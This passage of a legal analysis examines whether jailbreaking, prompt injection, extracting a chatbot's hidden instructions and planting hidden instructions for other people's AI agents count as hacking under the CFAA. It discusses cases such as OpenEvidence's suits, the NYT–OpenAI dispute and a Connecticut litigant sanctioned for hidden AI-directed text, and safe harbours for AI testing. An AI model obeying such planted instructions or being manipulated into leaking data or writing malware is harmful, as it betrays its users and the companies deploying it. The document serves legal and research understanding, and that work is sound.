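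Van Buren had a corrupt motive, but he was allowed to open the database. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that his motive did not turn permitted access into a crime.

Much of the argument was about the word "so" in the Act's definition of exceeding authorised access, which covers using permitted access to get information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took this to mean that Van Buren was not entitled to get the information in that way, for a private purpose. The majority thought "so" referred only to getting it through a computer that the person may use. On this reading, a clerk who opens a forbidden computer folder exceeds his access even if he could have asked for the same papers in hard copy. If he is allowed to open the folder, he does not exceed his access, whatever he wants the papers for.

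In the majority opinion in *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) treated authorization as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. She also gave practical reasons. Employers often say that work computers are for business only, so if breaking such a rule were a crime, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" would be criminals. According to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, the majority also objected that guilt would depend on whether an employer phrased a rule as a limit on use or on access. The government answered that its charging policy would prevent silly prosecutions, but this did not persuade the Court.

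Justice Clarence Thomas, in a dissent joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, compared Van Buren to a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. The comparison fits how people usually think about permission, which is often given for a particular purpose. The majority's best reply is about criminal law rather than morality. Ordinary users agree to many conditions on computers, often without reading them, and few people think every breach should carry a risk of prison.

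*The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, from the American Constitution Society, observes that under the old approach guilt could depend on what someone was thinking when he clicked a mouse. An improper purpose no longer turns permitted access into an offence under section 1030(a)(2). Since good intentions have never excused access without permission, guilt now depends almost entirely on whether the person had permission.

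### What can close a gate?

Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* points out that the Court left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers count as a closed gate or whether contracts and policies do too.

Suppose a website's terms of service allow customers to use the site "for personal shopping only", and a journalist uses it to compare prices for an article. She has broken a rule about the purpose of her use, which after *Van Buren* should not make her a criminal. But suppose the terms also forbid customers to open the staff directory, which has no password, and she opens it. She may have committed an offence if a written rule is enough to bar access, but not if only technology can bar it. Kerr's test would clear her because she did not get past a demand for proof of identity.

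The Act also allows private lawsuits, and lower courts have given some guidance in these civil cases. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026) contrasts two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the court concluded that collecting public data from a site with no authentication barrier was not access without authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, it found Power Ventures liable for getting round blocks on its internet addresses after Facebook had told it by letter to stop. Because Facebook had used both a letter and a technical barrier, the case does not show that a clause in the terms of service alone would have been enough.

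It may also be unclear whose permission counts. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent allegedly entered private pages of Amazon's site with customers' logins while evading the site's technical barriers. Perplexity replied that the account holders had told the agent to do it. PYMNTS described the case as pending in February 2026. *Van Buren* does not help much here, because nobody in that case disputed who controlled the database.

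### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four people. It covers only the CFAA, so a person who did not violate the Act may still have broken another law or a contract.

| Case | Permission | Likely result | Effect of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer searches a database he may open, but does it for money | He may open both the database and the record | No offence, after *Van Buren* | None, though his bribe may break other laws |
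| A researcher guesses a password, reads a page and changes nothing | None | An offence under (a)(2)(C) | A good motive is no defence, but may persuade prosecutors to drop the case; seeking profit can raise the maximum sentence |
| A hired tester breaks in as agreed | The client has agreed to the break-in | No offence, if the client had the right to agree | Little, as long as the tester does only what the client allowed |
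| A hired tester deliberately opens a server that the contract excludes | The client has agreed to tests of other servers only | Probably an offence if a technical barrier protected the server; unsettled if only the contract excluded it | As for the researcher |

The researcher fares worse under the CFAA than the officer, although most people would think better of the researcher. This follows from a rule about permission, and it is awkward for anyone who wants liability under the CFAA to match blame.

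The hired tester's position depends on the client's authority as well as the contract. A client that rents space on another company's machines may not be entitled to let anyone attack them. The result in the last row also depends on how the contract words the limit. If it allows tests of every server but only at night, a tester who starts at four in the afternoon has broken the contract. But he was allowed to enter those servers at night, so the reasoning in *Van Buren* suggests that he has committed no offence under (a)(2). If he reaches an excluded server by mistyping an address, he has not entered it intentionally.

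A tester who accidentally crashes a system he was allowed to enter may not be guilty of reckless damage or damage without fault, even if he exceeded his permission. Both offences apply only to access "without authorization", and their wording does not mention *exceeding* authorised access. He is at greater legal risk if the excluded server is a separate computer, because he arguably had no permission to enter it at all.

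### The 2022 charging policy

On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. Under the section *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* in the department's manual for prosecutors, they should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct "consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research".

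The defendant must have accessed the computer solely to find or fix flaws, taken care to avoid harm, and used the results primarily to improve security. The department excludes people who look for flaws to extort the owners, even if they call it research.

The researcher who guessed a password could qualify if he looked at one page, stopped and reported the weakness. Most of the hackers Denning interviewed probably could not, because they broke in to learn. A researcher who hoped for a reward or an invitation to speak at a conference might also worry about the word "solely". The definition is less strict about how the results are used, because promoting security only has to be the primary aim.

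The Department of Justice also limited when prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access. They may do so only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knew the facts that put one of them off limits. Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough. The department gave embellishing an online dating profile and checking sports scores at work as examples of conduct that should not be charged. For federal prosecutors, these limits settle much of what the Supreme Court left open.

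But access can be illegal even when a barrier fails to prevent it. The manual notes that technology often "permits" illegal access despite the owner's attempts to stop it, and gives the example of a user who is allowed to open only her own account but opens someone else's. The student's ten look-ups are close to this example. The fact that the chatbot answered would not clear her, because she knew from the first stranger's prescription that the records were not hers. She would have to persuade prosecutors that she had acted in good faith.

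The policy's main weakness is that it is not law. The manual states that the policy only guides government attorneys and creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. The department can withdraw it without asking Congress. The department has moved the 2022 announcement to an archive of material that may be out of date, but the policy was still in the manual in May 2026.

The policy also doesn't bind anyone outside the Justice Department. The CFAA lets a victim sue over damage or loss if, for instance, the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. The hypothetical company that spent $20,000 on checks after a harmless break-in could probably sue the intruder for that money, even if no prosecutor would charge him. EFF, a digital rights group, adds in its critique *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy leaves state anti-hacking laws untouched, some of which are even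 broader than the CFAA.

The policy's effect is also hard to judge. When Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, announced it, she said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. If so, the policy spared few researchers from prosecution. It may still have reassured researchers and their employers' lawyers, but JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* warns that they cannot treat it as a firm assurance, because the risk of civil suits remains.

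### Britain's proposed defence

The main British law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do anything intending to access a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. The attempt does not have to succeed. Section 2 sets a higher penalty for people who do this intending to commit a further offence, and section 3 covers unauthorised acts by people who intend to impair a computer or are reckless about impairing it.

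NCC Group, a security company that wants the law changed, complains that the Act bans unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive". This is right about motive but not quite about intent, since section 1 requires an intention to get access. As in the United States, wanting to help is not a defence for a researcher who knows he lacks permission.

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to change this with a "statutory defence" that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities" without fear of prosecution if they met certain safeguards, Computer Weekly reported. A defence in statute would be stronger than the American policy, because a defendant could rely on it in court and ministers could not withdraw it just by changing policy. In May 2026 the government announced that a National Security Bill would include the reform.

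The details of the defence disappointed the people who had campaigned for it. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported them a week later, citing sources briefed by officials. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, which companies based abroad already do continuously. Researchers would have to be British nationals with an accreditation held by only about 300 people, roughly 0.4 per cent of the country's security workforce. They would have to do the work themselves rather than direct others, and stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real.

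The duty to stop would cause the most trouble in practice. System owners routinely ask for proof before they act on a report, and a researcher who has to stop at the first sign of a flaw has none to give them. The duty is still reasonable, because confirming a flaw can mean reading somebody's data, as the student did. The rule could instead let researchers do the minimum needed to show that the flaw exists.

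The nationality and accreditation rules are harder to justify. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that such conditions would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Two people could run the same scan with the same aim, and only the accredited one would have a defence. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Accreditation makes it harder for a criminal to pose as a researcher, but so would requiring a prompt private report and a record of every step, which hobbyists could also provide.

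None of this is law yet, and the Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal. In late November, *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported that the government was likely to introduce the bill in 2027. Until then, British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher told The Record that he had raised concerns with a senior police officer after entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told him not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers say they cannot get professional insurance or instruct colleagues based on such a remark.

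### Germany

British companies say that their rivals in Germany work under a less restrictive law, and in one way they do. The main German offence, section 202a of the criminal code, applies only when someone overcomes a safeguard that specially protects the data. If the pharmacy's chatbot answered anyone who typed a number, the student could argue that there was no safeguard to overcome. The researcher who guessed a password could not make that argument.

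In Germany, too, experts want the law changed. In an August 2026 white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), the country's main computing society called for changes to German law and better procedures for reporting flaws. One section is titled with the question of whether people who find security holes have to keep them to themselves. The society also wants better treatment for volunteer researchers, whom the British proposal would mostly leave out.

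In late 2024 Germany's justice ministry drafted a more generous rule than the British one. Under the draft, access would not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a flaw and report it to someone who could fix it, and if the access was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft did not become law. Of these approaches, the draft comes closest to the hacker ethic's claim that intent is decisive, though good intent alone would not have been enough.

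### Does the law put researchers off?

Campaigners for reform say that fear of prosecution and lawsuits stops people from looking for security flaws. For a long time the evidence was mostly stories about individual researchers who had received threats. In 2017, Alexander Gamero-Garrido and three colleagues tried to study this systematically in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They asked a range of companies for explicit permission to test their products, and looked at whether the answer depended on who was asking. They also surveyed researchers online about their worries, the legal threats they had received, and how much each affected what they chose to work on.

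Asking about worries and threats separately was sensible. A researcher may avoid a product because someone else received a lawyer's letter, so counting threats alone would miss some of the deterrence. But people may also worry about the law and carry on anyway, so counting only worries could exaggerate it.

More recent evidence mostly shows that people are worried, and much of it comes from those who want the law changed. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a new defence in British law, reports that two thirds of respondents to a government call for information in 2021 were concerned about their legal protection. People who respond to such a call are likely to care about the issue already, so the figure is weak evidence about researchers in general. The campaign's *CSR Bill a "golden opportunity" to reform CMA* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NCC Group's chief scientist, Chris Anley,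 told members of Parliament that the Act puts defenders at legal risk for routine investigative steps. Anley knows the work well, but his company belongs to the campaign.

Industry bodies told The Record that some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. This report is more telling because it describes a change in behaviour. If it is true, the law is moving some research abroad as well as, or instead of, preventing it. However, the bodies gave no figures, and they too are arguing for reform.

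Better evidence would come from comparing research before and after a change in the law, or between countries that did and did not change it. The American policy of 2022 allows only an imperfect comparison, because private lawsuits and state laws did not change and the tools for finding flaws were also changing quickly. It is reasonable to believe that legal risk deters some researchers, especially those without an employer to pay for a lawyer, but nobody knows how many flaws go unreported as a result.

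## Does manipulating an AI model count as hacking?

After *Van Buren*, guilt under the CFAA depends mostly on whether a person entered a part of a computer that was off limits to him, and it is hard to say which parts of a chatbot are off limits. Suppose a man opens an ordinary account with a public chatbot that its makers have trained not to write malicious software. He words his request cleverly, and the chatbot writes some. He had permission to use the chatbot, guessed no password, and typed only where users are meant to type. But he got something he knew its makers had tried to keep from him.

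He has hacked the chatbot in the exploratory sense, because he made it do something its makers did not plan. Scholars disagree about whether he has also hacked it in the intrusion sense. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the CFAA's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question".

### Stop signs and a poker machine

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) addressed this question before today's chatbots existed. A footnote acknowledges the older meaning of hacking, technical exploration without malice, citing RFC 1392. The essay then sets that meaning aside in favour of the "more contemporary" one, so "hacking" in its title refers only to intrusion.

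"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" uses programs that recognise images or sounds as its main examples. Three of its authors had already shown that someone who understands such a program can alter a stop sign so that the program classifies it as a speed limit sign. The car's camera and software run normally but misidentify the sign, without anyone having broken into the car.

The nearest real case is *United States v. Kane*, in which a man won a lot of money after discovering that an electronic poker machine would declare him the winner if he pressed certain buttons in a certain order. According to Calo and colleagues, the court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but would not apply the CFAA, because he had not circumvented any security. The decision is unpublished, so it has little weight as precedent. Like the man with the chatbot, the gambler used only the controls that every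 customer gets. But unlike the poker machine's makers, who had not tried to block his sequence of buttons, the chatbot's makers had tried to stop it from writing malicious software.

Calo and colleagues invented five cases and found arguments on both sides of each. In one, an abusive man buys a television advertisement containing a sound that makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location. He has arguably transmitted a command to her device, but the device is designed to take voice commands. In another, an employee queries a company's medical model to work out private data about the patients whose records were used to train it. He had permission to use the model and "merely queried the model in surprising way".

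"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" describes dangers in reading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) either too broadly or too narrowly. If the head of a car company commits a computer crime by defacing stop signs near a rival's plant, a court may find it hard to explain why a woman who wears make-up to confuse an airport's cameras has not committed one. The CFAA also covers attempts, so she might be attempting an offence every time she passes a camera. A broad reading would also give researchers who test AI systems reason to worry.

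A narrow reading of "hacking" could leave customers poorly protected. The US Federal Trade Commission takes action against companies that do too little to prevent hacking, and if tricking a system is not hacking, companies may have less reason to make their products hard to trick. Calo and colleagues admit that their two worries conflict, and suggest that the commission could treat weak resistance to tricks as a separate kind of unfairness.

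This answer seems right. A system that is easy to manipulate has a security flaw, whether or not manipulating it counts as hacking. A narrow reading of the CFAA would not necessarily let the car company's head escape punishment either, because laws against tampering with road signs and injuring people are older than computers. Other laws are most likely to apply when someone gets hurt, so there is less reason to stretch the CFAA to cover those cases.

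### Eight attacks and two readings

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) tried to tell researchers more precisely what legal risks they faced. They imagined a paying customer of an image-recognition service, with terms of use based on Google's, and considered eight kinds of attack. At the time, some US appeal courts thought that using one's access for an improper purpose could be an offence, while others required the person to get past a technical barrier.

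Under the narrow reading, only two of the eight attacks violated the CFAA's main provision on access: tampering with a model before it reached its users, and exploiting ordinary flaws in the software it ran on. Both are familiar kinds of break-in applied to AI. Under the broad reading, only altering a query to get a wrong answer was clearly lawful. It was possibly an offence to copy a model by asking it many questions, or to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

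Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, as it largely did in *Van Buren* the following year. They also argued that this would improve security, because terms of use mainly deter honest researchers, who read them, while criminals ignore them. A company that cannot rely on its terms, they reasoned, has more reason to build real protection, and it can still sue for breach of contract. Their argument is plausible, but they did not show that companies had built better protection in the parts of the country where courts used the narrow reading than elsewhere.

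They were less convincing about the separate offence of causing damage, which they thought a customer would commit by getting a model to do a task its creators never planned. In their example, researchers got a picture-sorting program to count squares. It is hard to see what the researchers damaged if the service works exactly as before for the next customer. Three of the four were more careful in 2024, when they wrote that such repurposing could count as damage if it also affected other users.

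### Is a refusal a closed gate?

*Van Buren* left open what counts as a gate, which is the main point in dispute between the two more recent works. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a chatbot's content restrictions are gates. Code determines what the system may produce, so a user who deliberately gets around the code gains access he isn't permitted to have. On his view, what the system then writes is information obtained from a protected computer, even if nobody had stored it there. The user's intent is often obvious from the odd wording of the prompt.

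Kilovaty's best argument compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data, and the database runs them. Kerr considers such attacks unauthorised and illegal. Kilovaty thinks prompt injection should be treated the same way, because both get a system to do something its code normally prevents.

The comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks. A web form that asks for a surname is meant to receive data, so anyone who enters a command is misusing it. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) explains that language models do not separate data from commands, and that much of their usefulness comes from this. A chatbot's users are supposed to tell it what to do. Kerr, quoted in Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, condemns SQL injection partly because it violates norms about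 "the proper means of access to information on the server". Typing a request in English is the proper means of using a chatbot.

Kilovaty's claim about code also fits some restrictions better than others. Many services run a separate filter that blocks certain requests before the model receives them, and another that checks its answers. These are code in the usual sense. But a model may also refuse because of its training, or because the company has given it instructions in English. Kilovaty raises Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and concedes that it is difficult to apply to AI.

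Two recent rulings make a similar distinction under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent technical controls on access to copyrighted works. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to keep out, is not circumvention (Sookman, 2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that tests for telling humans from bots do count as access controls, even when any human can see the same content. By analogy, a ban in a chatbot's terms of use is like robots.txt, and a separate filter is more like a bot test. A trained refusal falls somewhere in between, because it often works but the right wording can get past it.

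Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, are more cautious than Kilovaty. They think there is a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the Act, and that good faith would not excuse a researcher who had no permission to use the system at all. For someone with an ordinary account, they find the answer depends on which passage of *Van Buren* a court relies on.

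Some passages suggest that a person exceeds his access only by *entering* a part of the computer that is closed to him. On this reading, a user who tricks a chatbot into revealing secrets does not exceed his access, just as a thief who stands outside a closed door and fools someone inside into telling him secrets has not gone in. Other passages refer to obtaining information in areas that are "off limits", which could include secrets the chatbot reveals.

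It is also unclear what counts as a separate area of a model. The box where users type, the hidden instructions and the model itself could be three areas or one. Albert and colleagues suggest that if a model is just a powerful database, it may have no separate areas, and they think this would widen liability. It seems more likely to narrow liability, because a user who is allowed to access a model with no separate areas cannot enter one that is off limits.

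For requests that only produce forbidden text, it is better to read "access" as entering a system. Under the theory in *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), a user who coaxes a chatbot into swearing against its instructions commits the same kind of offence as one who gets it to write malicious software. The paper offers ways to distinguish more serious manipulation from less serious, so that prosecutors would pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous acts. But the government promised to prosecute sensibly in *Van Buren*, and that did not persuade the Court.

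Kilovaty also says that the kind of content matters more than how effective the barrier was. If so, a law about the content would be simpler. Another company's model might write the same malicious software for anyone who asked, because nobody had trained it to refuse. The software would be just as dangerous, but under Kilovaty's theory only the person who got it from a model trained to refuse would have committed a crime.

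### Does plain English count as free speech?

Albert and colleagues consider another defence, that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects prompts as speech. In the closest case they found, from 2008, Boston's transit authority argued that students at MIT would violate the CFAA by giving a talk on how to ride the subway for free, because the talk would transmit information that could damage the authority's computers. The judge thought this stretched the word "information", which appears in the Act beside technical terms such as "code" and "command". The case was settled before he could explain his reasoning in an opinion.

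There are also arguments against the defence. An appeal court has held that the Constitution does not protect instructions meant for people to follow mechanically, and Albert and colleagues think a court could say the same of a prompt whose result the user can predict. They also accept that it should not matter much whether an attack is in English or code, though judges may be more sympathetic to English.

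The defence that someone used only ordinary sentences is most appealing when they asked the model only for text. It would be strange if it also protected someone who tricked a hospital's chatbot into revealing a patient's records, since con artists also use ordinary sentences and are still guilty of fraud.

### OpenAI and the *New York Times*

The best-known accusation that someone hacked an AI model by prompting it came from a copyright case. At the end of 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and attached examples of the chatbot reproducing them almost word for word. On 26 February 2024, OpenAI asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss parts of the suit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the opening of the motion, where OpenAI wrote that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's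 products". OpenAI said that the examples were "highly anomalous" and had taken tens of thousands of attempts to produce, and that this person had exploited a bug that OpenAI had promised to fix.

According to Carrier Management (2024), OpenAI also complained in the motion of "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". It called the person a "hired gun" without naming them, and it did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. Silicon Republic (2024) quotes another line from the motion: "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

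The *Times* replied two weeks later that the first few words or sentences of its articles were enough to make the model reproduce text it had memorised, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The newspaper objected that OpenAI was treating it as a wrongdoer for "detecting OpenAI's theft of The Times's own copyrighted content".

The two accounts may both be true. Some articles could have been easy to extract even if collecting the whole set took many attempts. The number of attempts matters in a copyright case because it affects how likely ordinary readers are to use ChatGPT to read the newspaper for free. But it does not show that anybody broke in, since a person can make many attempts without bypassing any barrier.

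"Deceptive" is also an odd word, because typing the beginning of an article is not a lie and it is unclear whom it deceives. Breaking the terms of use may be a breach of contract, but after *Van Buren* it is a poor basis for a charge of hacking. The exploratory sense of "hacking" fits much better, because somebody found that ChatGPT could be made to do something its makers had not planned. But OpenAI plainly meant the word to assign blame, which the exploratory sense does not do.

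No court appears to have decided whether the *Times* hacked anything, nearly three years after OpenAI said that the truth would "come out in the course of this case". A judge considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so OpenAI could not have won its motion with its own account of how the examples came about. Judge Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead in spring 2025. In November 2026, the Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for writers, described the combined suits against OpenAI as still pending.

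Albert and colleagues treat the filing as a warning that AI companies can describe carefully chosen prompts as hacking. The worry is reasonable even though OpenAI made no hacking claim, because a tester who embarrasses a company by showing what its model has memorised would be doing much what the *Times* did, and probably couldn't afford the lawyers. Longpre and colleagues also think developers could use the CFAA to sue researchers for using models in unintended ways.

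### Getting forbidden text

The examples in the *Times* case are one kind of forbidden text, and malicious software is another. A user who asks for either normally has permission to use the chatbot, but not for that purpose. The request doesn't harm the company's computers or change the service the next user gets.

Any harm to other people depends on what the chatbot writes and what happens to that text. A novelist and a thief might get the same working program from the same chatbot. The novelist wants two convincing paragraphs for a thriller, and the thief wants to empty bank accounts. They have the same permission, so the difference in blame must come from their aims and the risks they take. If the novelist then posts the program online to amuse his readers, he is reckless, even though his aim is innocent. It would be odd to call either man's wrongdoing trespass against the chatbot's owner,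 since the people most at risk are those whose money could be stolen.

### Revealing hidden instructions

Companies usually give a chatbot written instructions that users do not see, and often keep them secret from competitors. A user who gets the chatbot to reveal them has obtained something that already existed and the company meant to withhold. This makes Kilovaty's comparison with a database attack stronger here than for forbidden text. But the user still asks through the ordinary chat box, and the model reads the instructions each time it answers him. A court that requires entry into a separate area may find that he did not enter one. Courts have also generally held that merely disclosing information is not damage under the Act.

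A court came close to ruling on this question in 2025. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical professionals, sued three competitors, accusing them of using prompts to extract its secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports OpenEvidence's claim that one competitor, Pathway Medical, carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks. Pathway also allegedly posed as a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around a restriction on non-medical use.

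Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. It also accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's service under false pretences, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. OpenEvidence's lawyer, Stephen Broome, said that only the technical facts were new, because the law already protected "underlying computer code". But hidden instructions are often plain English rather than code, and even if they are a valuable secret, the person who learned them did not necessarily break in.

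None of the three suits seems to have produced a decision on hacking. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, another defendant, had bought Pathway. It settled with Veracity Health soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). It settled with Doximity in October 2026, according to *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026).

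Even a victory for OpenEvidence over Pathway might not have settled whether prompts alone can count as hacking, because a court could have relied on the allegedly stolen credentials, whose use is much closer to guessing a password. A clearer test case would involve a user with a genuine account who asks a health chatbot whether it has instructions to favour a sponsor's drug. He would be learning the company's secrets, as Pathway allegedly did, but for the benefit of patients, and under the CFAA his reason would not be a defence.

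### Obtaining another user's data

The case for calling manipulation an intrusion is strongest when a chatbot reveals a stranger's records. The student who read other people's orders through the pharmacy's chatbot used only the chat box provided for customers. But each order belonged to one customer, and it is natural to say, as the Justice Department's manual suggests, that the others were off limits to her. If courts adopt the entering reading for all purposes, they may have to say that she obtained the orders without entering the system, which seems too lenient.

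The company gave her permission to use the chatbot, but the strangers never gave her permission to read their records. They lose the same privacy whether she reads the records on purpose or by accident. Her intent mostly affects how much she is to blame.

People can lose privacy without anyone opening their records. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who questioned a model trained on hospital data and worked out from its answers whether a particular patient's record had been used to train it. If the hospital treats only one disease, knowing that someone was a patient there may be enough to reveal the diagnosis. The CFAA, which prohibits unauthorized access, is badly suited to this because the harm comes from an inference. A rule requiring companies to train models in ways that hide individual records would protect patients better, even from people who don't know about the law.

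### Planting instructions for someone else's agent

In the other three cases, the person who wants something asks for it himself. He can also put instructions in a web page, an email or a document for somebody else's AI agent to read. For example, a seller could hide an instruction on his product page that makes a visiting agent send him its owner's home address. He has every right to edit his page, he never touches the owner's computer, and the agent has her permission to read her details. The seller gets her address even though everybody has permission for what they do.

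Albert and colleagues point out that the person who uses the agent gets the access, and does so without bad intent. A prosecutor could argue that she was merely the seller's tool, but they call this a novel theory that a court might reject. Cornell Policy Review describes the result as a gap in which the attack succeeds although nobody technically exceeds their access.

A ruling from August 2026 may widen the gap. In March, the judge in Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit reversed the order, holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The agent worked through the customer's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The decision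 concerned a temporary order, and the judges said the result might differ for a more autonomous agent.

If the customer is the one who accesses the site, then the seller who planted the instruction apparently did not access it. But the ruling was about customers who wanted the agent to do what it did. A court could reasonably treat the case differently if a woman sent her agent to buy soap and did not ask it to give away her address.

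The offence of intentional damage may fit better, because it does not require access. The offender has to *cause* the transmission of a damaging command, and setting a trap for an agent arguably does that. Albert and colleagues are less sure, since the victim's agent arguably does the transmitting. Even if they are wrong, copying is not damage, so a seller whose instruction deleted the woman's photographs would be much easier to convict than one whose instruction copied them, though she might well prefer the deletion if she had a backup.

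Planting instructions is not wrong in itself. A researcher may put a harmless instruction on her own page to see whether her own agent obeys it, and website owners openly publish robots.txt files, which give instructions to other people's software. Hiding an instruction from human readers is more suspicious because it is good evidence that the writer expected them to object, though the researcher might also hide hers to make the test realistic.

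Courts have started to punish people for hiding instructions to AI, without relying on hacking law. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut case, hid text in his motions telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge noticed unusual white space while reading the file on paper, and sanctioned him on 6 August 2026. *Prompt Injection Hacking* also reports that a Brazilian labour court had punished lawyers for something similar in May. The Connecticut judge relied on the rule that people who file papers in court must do so in good faith, so he did not have to decide whether Elliott had accessed a computer or whether any AI had read the motions.

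## Rules that protect good-faith testing of AI systems

It is still unclear whether researchers can legally trick a chatbot. A company can remove much of this doubt for its own systems by announcing which tests it permits and promising not to sue people who carry them out, a promise known as a safe harbour. Software companies have long offered safe harbours to people who look for ordinary security flaws, and researchers now want AI companies to offer them to people who test what a model will say.

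Safe harbours promise to protect testers who follow stated rules, rather than everyone with good intentions, because a company cannot see intentions and a thief would claim to have good ones.

### Good faith as a list of duties

Longpre and colleagues drafted model terms for AI companies in March 2024, based on existing rules for security researchers. A tester must:

- test only the systems that the company has listed as open to testing;
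- avoid invading privacy, disrupting the service or destroying data;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days;
- if she comes across other people's data, stop, report it immediately and delete her copies.

HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other organisations, adds that research for the purpose of extortion is not in good faith.

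If the pharmacy had adopted these terms before the student mistyped her order number, they would have protected her as long as she stopped at the first stranger's prescription and wrote to the company. Trying two more numbers to find out whether it was a fluke would have broken the rule about other people's data, even though her motive had not changed. The pharmacy could check its logs for the orders she opened and its inbox for when she wrote, without having to guess at her motive.

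The duties also discourage thieves from posing as researchers. A thief can easily leave a friendly note, but if he reports the flaw at once and deletes the records, he gives up what he came for. Someone who cares only about the reward can follow every rule and get the same protection as an idealist, and the company seems to have no reason to object.

The duty to stop testing suits leaks better than it suits some flaws specific to AI. A tester can prove that a pharmacy's chatbot leaks data by getting it to reveal one stranger's prescription. But a researcher who suspects that a bank's chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names may need to compare thousands of answers to requests that differ only in the name, and many services limit how quickly a user may send requests. Good terms for this kind of research would have to let her keep testing.

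### Seven developers in 2024

Longpre and colleagues also reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of service for popular AI systems generally banned jailbreaks and other ways of getting around a model's safeguards, regardless of who tried them or why. A company could enforce the ban by closing a researcher's account, which she might need for her other work.

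Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney more often than any of the others. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had helped to show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning and did not refund his subscriptions.

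Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Some of the seven companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered ordinary security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes a promise of protection much less useful to someone whose findings embarrass the company.

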